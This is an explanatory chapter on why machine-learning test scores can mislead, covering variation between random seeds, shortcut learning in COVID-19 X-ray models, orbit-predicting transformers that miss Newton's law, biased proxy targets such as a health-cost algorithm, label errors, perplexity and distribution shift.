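Fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, trained with different random seeds, averaged 75.9% on ImageNet, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary pictures did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones. The differences between copies show that the training data did not fully determine what each copy learned, and that the rest depended on the seed. If all the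 copies had lost the same amount, the cause could have been the difficulty of the pictures or a shortcut that every copy used. A larger classifier trained on much more data reached 86.2% on ImageNet, but its copies still varied about twenty times as much on low-contrast pictures as on ordinary ones.

The team's genetic example closely resembles the hospital example of nights and bills. Some genetic variants nearly always occur together, so a model that predicts a trait from someone's genes can use any variant in such a group. The team built 1,000 models of pressure inside the eye from the records of mostly British people, using a different choice of variants for each. The models performed about equally well on other British people, but their performance varied far more on people of other backgrounds. Their ranking in one population only weakly predicted their ranking in the other (the rank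 correlation was 0.135, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation).

The team also tested whether language models use gender as a shortcut. They made 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, by running the initial training five times and the further training twenty times on each result. All the versions were 96.0% to 96.5% accurate at working out whom a pronoun refers to. In the stress test, the pronoun could refer to someone in a named profession, and the rest of the sentence showed whether it did, so using "he" or "she" should have made no difference. It did, and the effect was correlated with the actual share of women in each profession, with correlations ranging from 0.26 to 0.51 across the versions.

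The medical results are more mixed. Ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease varied more on photographs from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the usual test set. Two of them had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the unfamiliar one. For a model of skin conditions, chance could easily explain most of the extra variation between copies within each skin type. Only one skin type showed more variation than chance could easily explain, and the team calls this result exploratory.

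Newer models have the same problem. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) six times adapted a speech recogniser built on a two-billion-parameter language model. Each run started from the same weights but used a different random seed, which could affect only the order of the training examples and *dropout*, the random switching-off of parts of the network during training. On held-out audiobook recordings, the six word error rates differed by at most 0.04 points. On Common Voice, another collection of recordings, they spanned 8.57 points, and the run with the best audiobook score did worst.

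More data reduced the seed's influence only when the data also became more varied. When Ginjala and colleagues increased their data from 100 to 460 hours of clear recordings, their measure of unequal treatment between groups of speakers varied more from seed to seed. It varied less after they added 500 hours of harder recordings, but this increased both the amount and the variety of data, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

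These results limit what a comparison of two scores can show. The margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality applies to one finished model, but researchers usually want to know whether one training method is better than another. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) points out that if two runs of the same method can differ significantly, a significant difference between single runs of two methods may be weak evidence that one method is better. It includes the variation between seeds in the statistical comparison, which raises the evidence needed to make that claim.

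### Chest X-rays and COVID-19

Retraining exposes a shortcut only if some of the copies avoid it. When the shortcut predicts the labels better than the real signs do, every well-trained copy will use it. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin-cancer model that relied on the ink surgeons had used to mark suspicious moles. The ink reflected the doctors' judgement, which may have drawn on information missing from the photograph, so the most accurate model for those photographs had to use it. In practice, the model would be used on moles that no doctor had marked yet.

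In 2020 many research groups reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) built networks using the same methods. The groups had typically published directions for building their models instead of the models themselves. Because training involves randomness, the same directions can produce a range of models, as DeGrave explained in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*.

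The training data in these recipes made shortcuts possible. In DeGrave and colleagues' version, the 408 images of COVID-19 patients came from journal figures and websites, and the 112,120 images of other patients came from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources, such as the lettering on the image or the patient's posture, therefore matched the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave and colleagues assembled a second dataset from hospitals around Valencia, Spain, where they expected fewer such differences.

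DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both. On held-out images from the dataset used in training, the AUROC was 0.992 in one case and 0.995 in the other. On the other dataset, it fell to 0.76 and 0.70. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, so the networks lost about half of their advantage over guessing. Complexity didn't explain the drop, because simpler networks lost as much. The drop also remained when the team counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it. They checked this because the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so the journal figures might have shown more obvious disease.

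To find the shortcuts, the team used heat maps of the image regions that most affected the output. These often highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body. The team then swapped the letters between an image of a COVID-19 patient and an image of someone without it. The network's predicted probability of COVID-19 for the person without it rose from about one in a million to about one half. As a control, the team swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and only four had a larger effect.

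Testing at a new hospital doesn't expose every shortcut. The networks could also recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, and could still do so in the other dataset. If more men than women have COVID-19 in both places, a network can gain accuracy in both by recognising men. DeGrave and colleagues therefore attribute only a minority of their networks' performance to signs of the disease.

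Better data removes some opportunities for shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes models that each detect one kind of shortcut in a dataset. These models showed that image sharpness and contrast predicted the diagnosis in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Starting from a large pretrained image model does not remove the need for better data. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) argues that a shortcut remains available if such a model can recognise a feature that correlates with the label. Its example is the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung and that some models use to identify the condition.

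### Planets without gravity

In the 17th century Johannes Kepler could predict the planets accurately by treating their orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a force that also explains much else. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a neural network that predicts orbits as well as Kepler did has also learned Newton's force.

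They simulated 10 million sequences, each recording the positions of the sun and planets in a different solar system at regular intervals. They then trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, on these sequences to predict the next position. It scored above 0.9999 out of 1 on held-out solar systems, measured by R-squared, the scale used in the Fragile Families Challenge.

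In Newton's mechanics, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies make up the *state*, which determines how the bodies will move. Vafa and colleagues devised the *inductive bias probe* to test whether the transformer works from the state. A learner given only a few examples has to guess the rest, and its *inductive bias* is its tendency to guess in some ways rather than others. The probe tests whether those guesses are based on the state.

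1. Make 100 small datasets of 100 examples each. In every dataset the output is a different simple function of the state.
2. Train a separate copy of the transformer a little further on each dataset.
3. Have all 100 copies predict outputs for the same new inputs.
4. For each pair of inputs $x_i$ and $x_j$, measure how similar the predictions are across the copies:

$$\hat{I}(x_i, x_j) = -\,\mathbb{E}_D\left[(\hat{m}_D(x_i) - \hat{m}_D(x_j))^2\right]$$

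5. Do the same for an *oracle*, a simple model that receives the true state as its input, and compare the two results.

Here $\hat{m}_D$ is the copy trained on dataset $D$, and the average runs over the datasets. A value of 0 means that every copy gives the two inputs the same output. The probe measures whether inputs with similar states get similar predictions, not whether any single prediction is correct, since 100 examples leave several reasonable ways to continue. A transformer that worked from the state would match the oracle, but this one didn't. Its copies often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for nearly identical ones.

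Vafa and colleagues also tested for gravity directly. They trained the transformer further on the planets of our own solar system and gave it the true force at 1% of the points. Its predictions of the force elsewhere were poor. They then trained it on forces in thousands of other solar systems and used *symbolic regression*, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to summarise its predictions. Newton's law says that the force is proportional to $m_1 m_2 / r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses and $r$ is the distance between them. Five samples of solar systems gave five other formulas:

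| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| 1 | $\left(\sin\left(\frac{1}{\sin(r - 0.24)}\right) + 1.45\right) \cdot \frac{1}{1/r + m_2}$ |
| 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\, m_1))$ |
| 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| 4 | $\sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m_1)$ |
| 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

Three of the formulas leave out the distance, and none contains both masses. The search was able to find Newton's law, because it recovered the law in all five samples when applied to the oracle's predictions. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. The evidence that the transformer did not learn Newton's law is stronger than the evidence that it learned five other laws, because a search for formulas always returns a formula, even when the predictions it fits are mostly error.

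A second experiment suggests that such a network instead learns just enough about the board to determine the legal next moves. Transformers trained on move sequences from the board game Othello almost always predict a legal next move. Vafa and colleagues gave every board position a random label of 0 or 1, trained copies of these transformers on a few examples and looked at how the copies labelled other positions. The copies were more likely to confuse two different positions if both allowed the same next moves. When the researchers trained a network to reconstruct the whole board, it often got pieces wrong but still produced a board with the right set of legal moves, which is all it needs to predict the next move.

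### Getting the force back

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the missing force to the design of the transformer and its training. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate symbol, so at the start of training the network had no information that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. Even after training on 20 billion symbols, it had learned only a rough map of space, from which it is hard to compute the distances that gravity depends on. When Liu and colleagues tried to predict a bin's true position from the network's internal numbers for it, the R-squared was about 0.86.

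They therefore gave the network plain coordinates. With these, however, small errors in one predicted position carried over into the next, and the predicted planets soon fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Adding random noise to the past positions during training made the network robust to such errors, and it then predicted better than the version with bins.

Force still didn't emerge fully until they changed how many past positions the network could use. For a short time step $\Delta t$, the next position is approximately

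$$\vec{r}(t + \Delta t) \approx 2\vec{r}(t) - \vec{r}(t - \Delta t) + \Delta t^2\, \vec{a}(t)$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and gravity enters through the acceleration $\vec{a}$. A network that sees only the last two positions can be accurate only by computing something equivalent to the force. A network that sees 100 positions can fit an ellipse through them and continue the curve. To see which quantities each network had computed, Liu and colleagues used *linear probes*, which try to reproduce a known quantity as a weighted sum of a network's internal numbers. The R-squared values were:

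| Past positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Liu's reply explains Vafa's result without overturning it. Liu's task was also easier, because all the simulated planets circle the same sun and their acceleration depends only on position, whereas Vafa's solar systems had suns and planets of many different masses. A linear probe can show that a quantity is present inside the network, but not that the network uses it. For the network with two positions, the equation gives a good reason to think it does.

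The test score is still a valid measure of prediction in both experiments. An R-squared above 0.9999 correctly describes the error on more orbits from the same simulation. But a network can predict orbits accurately by fitting ellipses, as Kepler did, or by computing forces, as Newton did. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, the networks given more past positions fit ellipses and were more accurate, because an ellipse through many points is less sensitive to noise. Developers who chose by test error would therefore have discarded the networks that compute forces.

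For predicting ordinary orbits, that would be the right choice. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, accept that a good record of predictions justifies trusting further predictions, but deny that it justifies a claim about mechanism, because the record compares only outcomes, which a model can get right by other means. The choice matters more when conditions differ from those in training. Liu and colleagues speculate that a force-based network would do better there. *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (2026) tested five designs of physics model under 25 sets of conditions. Each did well under some and badly under others, which a single average score had hidden. Larger models and more pretraining didn't reliably remove the weak spots.

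### Telling equally accurate models apart

Equally accurate models that rely on different features differ only on cases where those features lead to different predictions, so a test has to create or find such cases. One way is to train without one source of data, such as a hospital or a type of camera, and then test on that source. This exposes shortcuts that are peculiar to the remaining sources, but misses any that the left-out source shares, such as the patients' sex in the X-ray study. It is also impossible if all the positive cases come from one source, because leaving that source out leaves no positive cases to learn from. DeGrave and co-author Janizek therefore recommend that every hospital in a study contribute images of patients with and without the disease.

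Another way is to change one feature and keep everything else the same, as in the swap of letters between X-rays. This gives direct evidence of whether the model relies on the feature, whereas finding the feature in the model's internal numbers does not. In *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), Zhang started with a model of tissue images whose internal numbers could be used to identify the hospital of origin with an AUROC of 0.948. Removing most of this information lowered that figure to 0.579 but lowered the AUROC for detecting disease only from 0.982 to 0.961, so the diagnosis hardly depended on information about the hospital.

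Altering an input tests only the features that somebody thought to alter. It can also be hard to change one feature alone. A hospital that treats sicker patients may use a particular scanner, so part of what looks like reliance on the scanner may be reliance on how ill the patients are. The random patches in the X-ray study dealt with a simpler worry, that any edit of that size might have changed the output.

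The inductive bias probe can detect differences that don't depend on a single visible feature, but it takes a hundred rounds of extra training and access to the model's weights, so Vafa and colleagues couldn't run it on commercial language models. It also needs a hypothesis about what the model might have learned. They could look for Newton's law because they knew it and had generated the orbits from it. A scientist who hopes a network has discovered an unknown law has no known answer to compare the network with. Oh and Jin conclude that the evidence then has to come from outside the model, for example from independent theory, similar systems whose workings are known, or experiments on the phenomenon.

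## Was the model trained to predict the right thing?

Test accuracy can't show whether the model was trained to predict the right thing, because any fault in the target is also in the test labels, as with the invented hospital's readmissions. Finding a wrong target requires information that the labels don't contain.

Expected error depends on the label $Y$ but not on the construct $Y^*$. A model can therefore have low error on $Y$ even when $Y$ differs greatly from $Y^*$. Improving the model doesn't fix this, because a better predictor of $Y$ also reproduces the differences between $Y$ and $Y^*$ more accurately.

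### An algorithm that predicted costs

Many American health systems offer extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs. These programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial algorithms to choose the patients. By industry estimates, such algorithms score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used. Outsiders rarely get to see such an algorithm's inputs, predictions and target, but the researchers had all three for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital.

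The algorithm took a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses and medications but not race, and predicted each patient's total medical costs in the following year. The hospital automatically selected patients for its programme if their predicted risk was above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider enrolling their patients above the 55th.

The algorithm predicted costs almost equally well for Black and White patients. At the median risk score, Black patients went on to cost \$5,147 and White patients \$4,995. In the top 5%, the figures were \$35,541 and \$34,059. An auditor who compared predictions with labels would have found little wrong, even if they had checked each group separately.

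But Black patients were much sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, against 3.8 for White patients. They also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function and more severe anaemia. Obermeyer and colleagues calculate that the difference in blood sugar alone implies a 30% difference in mortality.

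Both findings can be true because the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost \$1,801 less a year on average. Possible reasons include difficulty getting to a clinic, competing demands from work and children, discrimination, and distrust of doctors. An accurate prediction of cost therefore ranks Black patients below White patients who are just as ill.

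To estimate how many places this affected, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%. Doctors had corrected little of this disparity. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

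The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the data and training process but changed the target to an index of health and cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, gives a British example of the same fault. The Department for Work and Pensions wanted to detect fraudulent benefit claims, but fraud requires intent, which is hard to establish. Its algorithm used inaccurate claims as a proxy, so honest mistakes counted as fraud.

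### Labels with mistakes in them

The cost records were accurate, but they measured the wrong thing. *Label noise* is a different fault, in which labels meant to record the construct itself are sometimes incorrect.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 X-rays labelled "ill" or "healthy", and 900 of the labels are right. A model agrees with 950 labels, so its test accuracy is 95%. Its true accuracy depends on where the 50 disagreements fall:

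| All 50 disagreements fall on | Right where the label is right | Right where the label is wrong | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 900 | 50 | 95% |
| Right labels | 850 | 0 | 85% |

With only two possible labels, a model that disagrees with a wrong label must be right. Any other split of the 50 disagreements gives a true accuracy between 85% and 95%, and the test score doesn't show which split occurred.

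In this example, the model must also have repeated some of the labellers' mistakes. Only 900 labels are right, so at least 50 of the 950 labels it matched are wrong. If the mistakes were random, even a perfect model would match only about 90% of the labels. A score well above that suggests the mistakes follow a pattern the model could learn, for instance because the radiologists who labelled the images all tend to miss the same sign.

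When mistakes are pure chance and occur at rate $e$, a model with true accuracy $a$ has an expected score of

$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e = e + (1-2e)a$$

With $e = 0.1$, a model that is right 95% of the time scores 86%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 82%. Random label errors therefore lower the scores of good models and shrink the gaps between them, but don't change their expected order. Systematic label errors can reverse the order, because a model gains points by repeating them.

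### Annotators as measuring instruments

Many labels are judgements by human *annotators*, so whether the mistakes are systematic depends on how people make those judgements. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat annotation the way survey researchers treat answers to a questionnaire, as a measurement with several sources of error. They write the error of annotator $i$ on item $j$ on occasion $t$ as

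$$\epsilon_{ijt} = \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$$

Here $\beta_j$ is the difficulty of the item, $\rho_i$ is the effect of the annotator's lasting tendencies, such as a lack of expertise, and $\sigma_{ijt}$ is the effect of passing circumstances, such as tiredness. Hiring more annotators helps average out the last two effects, but it doesn't help with an item that nearly everyone misreads.

Some tasks may have no single right label. Two people can disagree about whether a remark is offensive even if each gives the same answer every time. For such tasks, Chew and colleagues give each annotator a separate truth for each item, equal to the shared interpretation plus a personal deviation. If a test for such a task uses the majority's label, accuracy measures agreement with the majority.

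They applied the idea to 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators had decided whether the second sentence of each pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and had explained their answers. Two months later the same people judged the pooled answers and explanations, including their own, without being told whose they were. When the researchers counted departures from the consensus as errors, ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of an error. When they counted only answers that annotators later rejected as their own mistakes, errors depended mostly on the annotator and very little on the item.

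Chew and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement on this task reflects stable personal interpretations. The evidence comes from one task and four people, and the ninefold figure is partly circular because the researchers identified ambiguous items from the annotations themselves. They also point out that annotators would produce the same pattern of agreement whether they shared a crude rule of thumb or a considered view. The analysis was possible only because the dataset included every annotator's answers. When a dataset includes only the majority label, anyone who later uses it for testing cannot see the disagreement.

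### Outcomes recorded for only some cases

A dataset has *selective labels* when an earlier decision determines whether anyone sees the outcome. A court, for example, can learn whether a defendant reoffends on bail only if it grants bail, and a bank can learn whether an applicant repays a loan only if it makes the loan.

Suppose judges release 700 of 1,000 defendants, and a model is right about 560 of those 700. Its test accuracy is 80%. The records don't show what the other 300 would have done if released, so the model's accuracy on all 1,000 defendants could be anywhere from 56%, if it is wrong about all 300, to 86%, if it is right about all of them. More years of records from the same judges would not narrow this range.

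We can narrow the range only by making an assumption, for example that detained defendants would have behaved like released defendants of the same age and criminal record. The assumption fails if judges detained people for reasons missing from the data, such as a threat made in court.

Darmon, Sinha and colleagues (2026) describe a case from Meta in *proxymate*, a paper on checking proxies. They altered the figures for confidentiality but say that relative sizes are intact. Meta wanted to know how common scams were on a messaging platform. The data covered more than a million accounts, and experts had reviewed about 42,000 of them, mostly from a queue in which suspicious accounts were overrepresented. The experts found scams in 31.9% of the accounts they reviewed, but the estimate fell to 3.0% when the team weighted the sample to resemble the whole platform.

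The team had also tested three cheaper substitutes for expert review, one using other human reviewers and two using language models. These did well on the kinds of accounts that filled the queue, but after the same reweighting they caught only 17% to 32% of the scams, and the team rejected all three. Some kinds of account were so rare in the queue that the reweighting relied on very few examples, so the 3.0% is uncertain.

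One dataset can have several of these faults. COMPAS is a commercial score that American courts use to judge the risk of reoffending. Coston notes that the usual data for testing it cover only defendants who had the opportunity to reoffend, and record re-arrests instead of crimes. Many crimes never lead to an arrest, and police are more likely to arrest members of some groups for the same behaviour.

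### Checking the target against other measures

The most direct check is to compare the model's scores with a separate measure of what the model is meant to predict, one that wasn't used to make the labels, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with blood tests. The hypothetical hospital could look up its former patients in a death register or phone a sample of them.

The second measure is usually imperfect too. Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, work out when it can still reveal a problem. They ask whether people with the same score $s$ have the same average value of the construct whichever group $A$ they belong to:

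$$\mathbb{E}[Y^* \mid s, A = a] = \mathbb{E}[Y^* \mid s] \quad \text{for every group } a$$

Suppose health affects the second measure, and group membership affects it only through health. If the measure differs between Black and White patients with the same score, their health must differ too. Finding no difference is weaker evidence that their health is the same, because noise in the measure can obscure a real difference.

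The number of chronic conditions may not meet this requirement, because a condition enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it. Black patients in the study made fewer outpatient visits than White patients (4.31 a year against 4.94), so more of their illnesses may have gone undiagnosed. In that case, the true gap in health was larger than the recorded 4.8 conditions against 3.8. Blood test results don't depend on a diagnosis, but they exist only for patients who had the tests.

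Mhasawade and colleagues also warn against trying to make a model fairer when fairness is measured against a biased proxy. For example, a developer might fit separate cost models for Black and White patients so that the predictions match each group's costs more closely. The scores would then reflect the difference in spending between the groups more accurately, which can make them less fair as a guide to health.

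### Training on rival targets

Obermeyer and colleagues also trained three new models on the same data with different targets. One predicted total costs, one predicted avoidable costs from emergency visits and hospital stays, and one predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up. On held-out patients, they looked at the top 3% by each model's predictions and calculated what share of each outcome those patients accounted for:

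| Training target | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of chronic conditions | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Obermeyer and colleagues call the predictive performance of the three models notably similar, since the best and worst differ by at most 4.4 percentage points on any outcome. This slightly overstates the similarity, because the model trained to predict costs captured almost a third fewer chronic conditions than the model trained to predict chronic conditions. But the Black share of the top group varied far more, from 14.1% to 26.7%.

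On each outcome, the model trained to predict that outcome did best, so the scores can't determine which target to use. Retraining shows how much the choice matters and who gains or loses by it, but choosing still requires a view of what the programme is for. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that such programmes mainly prevent sudden deteriorations, which is a reason to predict avoidable costs rather than total costs. They also point out that the programmes do this by managing chronic conditions, which is a reason to predict those conditions instead.

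### Testing for an outcome the model should not predict

Coston's test approaches the problem from the other side, by asking whether a model predicts something it shouldn't. The analyst names one or more *permissible* proxies $Y_1, \ldots, Y_M$ for the construct and one *impermissible* outcome $\tilde{Y}$, such as race. *Loss discriminance* holds when

$$\mathbb{E}[L_{\tilde{Y}}] > \mathbb{E}[L_{Y_j}] \quad \text{for all } j = 1, \ldots, M$$

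where $L_Y$ is the model's loss when $Y$ counts as the right answer. In words, the model predicts every permissible outcome better than it predicts the impermissible one. With several permissible proxies, the test works as follows.

1. On separate data, convert the model's scores into calibrated probabilities, once for each outcome.
2. For each person in the test data, calculate the loss on every outcome and rank the losses from smallest to largest.
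3. Average the rank of the impermissible outcome over all people.
4. Shuffle each person's losses among the outcomes many times, and count how often chance alone produces an average rank this high.

If chance rarely does so, the result is "discriminant", which counts as evidence that the model is not predicting the impermissible outcome. Any other result is inconclusive, because the cause may be either the model or a shortage of test data.

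Coston tried this on a simple model of law school admissions that used admission test scores and college grades to predict whether a student's first-year grades would be above the median. The permissible proxies were first-year grades, overall grades and passing the bar exam. Compared with these three outcomes, gender was the worst predicted for 45.7% of people and the best predicted for only 2.4%, so the model passed for gender. Race, which the data recorded only as white or non-white, was the best predicted for 91%, so the test did not establish discriminant validity. A variant of the model trained to conceal race didn't pass either.

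The race result is hard to interpret because 93% of the people in the data were white. The test used *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the actual outcome. A calibrated model with no information about individuals would give everyone a 93% chance of being white, for an average log loss of about 0.25, and a 50% chance of above-median grades, for a log loss of 0.69. So even a useless model predicts race better than grades by this measure. The AUROC is more informative here because it doesn't depend on the size of the groups. It was 0.89 for race and 0.63 for first-year grades, so the scores did carry a lot of information about race.

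The average rank is also a looser standard than the definition. An impermissible outcome that always ranked third out of four would pass, even though the model predicted one of the permissible outcomes worse than the impermissible one.

Coston tested COMPAS with a version of the test that uses a single permissible proxy. The proxy was re-arrest within two years, and the two impermissible outcomes were being Black and being under 25. Neither result was conclusive, though the p-value for race was 0.0255, just above the threshold of 0.025. As Coston stresses, passing would not have shown that re-arrest is a good measure of crime, because the test takes the permissible proxies as given.

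Testing whether the scores predict race would also have revealed little about the health-cost algorithm, because Black and White patients had nearly the same average score (the 52nd and 50th percentiles, respectively). The fault was that Black patients were in worse health than White patients with the same score, and only a measure of health could show that.

### When a proxy is all there is

Every alternative to cost in the health example is also a proxy, so refusing to use proxies would mean making no predictions of health need. Obermeyer and colleagues say that no single, precise measure of health exists, and they consider the manufacturer's choice of cost reasonable. Insurers record costs well, the programme was partly meant to save money, and the Society of Actuaries had used cost to judge the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind.

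Other outcomes can be measured, but too late to be useful. A financial risk team at Meta wanted to know whether a product change affected how many customers failed to pay, but finding out takes more than 60 days. The team considered using a model's immediate predictions instead. Darmon and colleagues checked these predictions against 22 past experiments, which included 27 comparisons between versions. The predictions were poor for individual customers, but the experiment effects estimated from them had an R-squared of 0.82 with the effects on actual nonpayment, and the direction was correct in 23 of the 27 comparisons. The team approved the predictions for deciding whether a change helped or hurt, but not for measuring by how much.

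Darmon and colleagues describe six uses of proxies at Meta, four of which passed such checks and two of which failed. This supports using proxies, but the payment team could run its check only because the real outcome eventually became known. For health need or undetected crime, the real outcome never becomes known, so the best available evidence is agreement among several imperfect measures, preferably ones that don't share flaws.

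### Predicting text and giving correct answers

Language models first learn from a proxy that is easy to state. In *pretraining*, developers adjust the model to predict the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, in a huge collection of text. They score the result by *perplexity*:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \log p_k\right)$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and $N$ is the number of tokens. If $p_k$ is always one half, the perplexity is 2, the same as for a choice between two equally likely tokens. The logarithm of perplexity is the average log loss.

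Users mostly want correct answers, but the model is trained to predict whatever people wrote. If 70% of the texts that answer some question repeat the same mistake, the best predictor of those texts gives the mistake a probability of 70%. Later training can correct this, but it often rewards answers that a second model rates highly, and those ratings are another proxy for what users want.

Perplexity and correctness can come apart even when every text is true. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, consider a model that answers two-choice questions with accuracy $a$ and always has the same confidence $c$ in its answer. Its log-perplexity is

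$$-a \log c - (1-a) \log(1-c)$$

Two invented models show what this implies:

| Model | Accuracy | Confidence | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 80% | 80% | 1.65 |
| Overconfident | 85% | 99% | 2.01 |

The overconfident model is right more often but has worse perplexity, because perplexity penalises confident mistakes heavily. Ranking the models by perplexity would suit someone who relies on their probabilities, but not someone who only needs answers.

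Averaging over a long text can hide a decisive mistake. Suppose a model has to copy 1,000 binary digits. It predicts the first 999 correctly with complete certainty but gives the correct last digit a probability of only 1%. The copy will almost certainly be wrong, yet the perplexity is about 1.005, close to the perfect value of 1. Veličković and colleagues prove a related result for a wide class of transformers. If such a model can copy every opening stretch of some endless string of digits correctly and with complete confidence, there are other long strings that it copies wrongly while its log-perplexity approaches zero. They observed the effect in a small transformer and, with more noise, in Google's Gemma 3 4B. The proof does not establish that users often run into such strings.

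In late 2026 two leading AI companies disagreed about how well perplexity measures capability. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use it to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. At the same time, OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models on a fixed, held-out sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that this log-perplexity had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then.

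There is some evidence that the measure tracks more than skill at predicting code. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that the log-perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and that OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems once it fell to about 0.76.

Jared Kaplan, a cofounder of Anthropic, replied on December 4. He published Anthropic's curve but noted that each company measures perplexity on its own code, so the figures are not comparable. A common test set would make them comparable, provided every company kept it out of its training data.

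His other objection, that a measure taken at the end of pretraining can't show capability gained later, would remain even with a common test set. OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same log-perplexity, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on an index of capability that Anthropic uses internally, and the difference arose after pretraining. Kaplan expects that a limit on perplexity alone would lead companies to put more effort into *reinforcement learning*, the later stage that rewards a model for high-scoring outputs, and he warns that this may be more dangerous. Anthropic's index is also a proxy for capability, and outsiders can't easily check it. Kaplan also raised the idea of placing outside evaluators inside the companies.

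## Will the score hold when conditions change?

A model with the right target and a sound test score can still do badly next year, because the score applies to the population tested and next year's patients may come from a different one. A *distribution shift* is any difference between the data used to compute a test score and the data the model receives in use. Depending on what changed, a shift can leave a model's accuracy unchanged or eliminate nearly all of it.

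### Three kinds of shift

We can write the joint distribution of the features $X$ and the label $Y$ as a product in two ways:

$$P(X, Y) = P(X)\,P(Y \mid X) = P(Y)\,P(X \mid Y)$$

The names for shifts depend on which factor changes. In *covariate shift* the inputs change, but their relation to the outcome stays the same:

$$P_{\text{use}}(X) \neq P_{\text{test}}(X), \qquad P_{\text{use}}(Y \mid X) = P_{\text{test}}(Y \mid X)$$

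Suppose the invented hospital's model is right for 90% of patients under 65 and 70% of older ones. If 40% of patients are older, its accuracy is 82%. The hospital then opens a geriatric ward, the older share rises to 70%, and accuracy falls to 76%, although patients with the same characteristics have the same risk as before. The hospital could have calculated the 76% in advance by reweighting its old test results, as long as the old test set contained enough patients like the new ones.

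In *prevalence shift*, also known as label shift, the outcome becomes more or less common, but people who have it look the same as before, and so do people who don't:

$$P_{\text{use}}(Y) \neq P_{\text{test}}(Y), \qquad P_{\text{use}}(X \mid Y) = P_{\text{test}}(X \mid Y)$$

During a flu epidemic far more people have flu, but their symptoms are the ones flu always causes.

In *concept shift* the relation between input and outcome changes:

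$$P_{\text{use}}(Y \mid X) \neq P_{\text{test}}(Y \mid X)$$

The hypothetical hospital records a return only when a patient comes back to its own wards. If a neighbouring hospital closes, patients who would have gone there come back here instead, so a patient with the same age, length of stay and history has a higher chance of a recorded return than before. Reweighting the old test results doesn't help, because they include no patients discharged after the closure.

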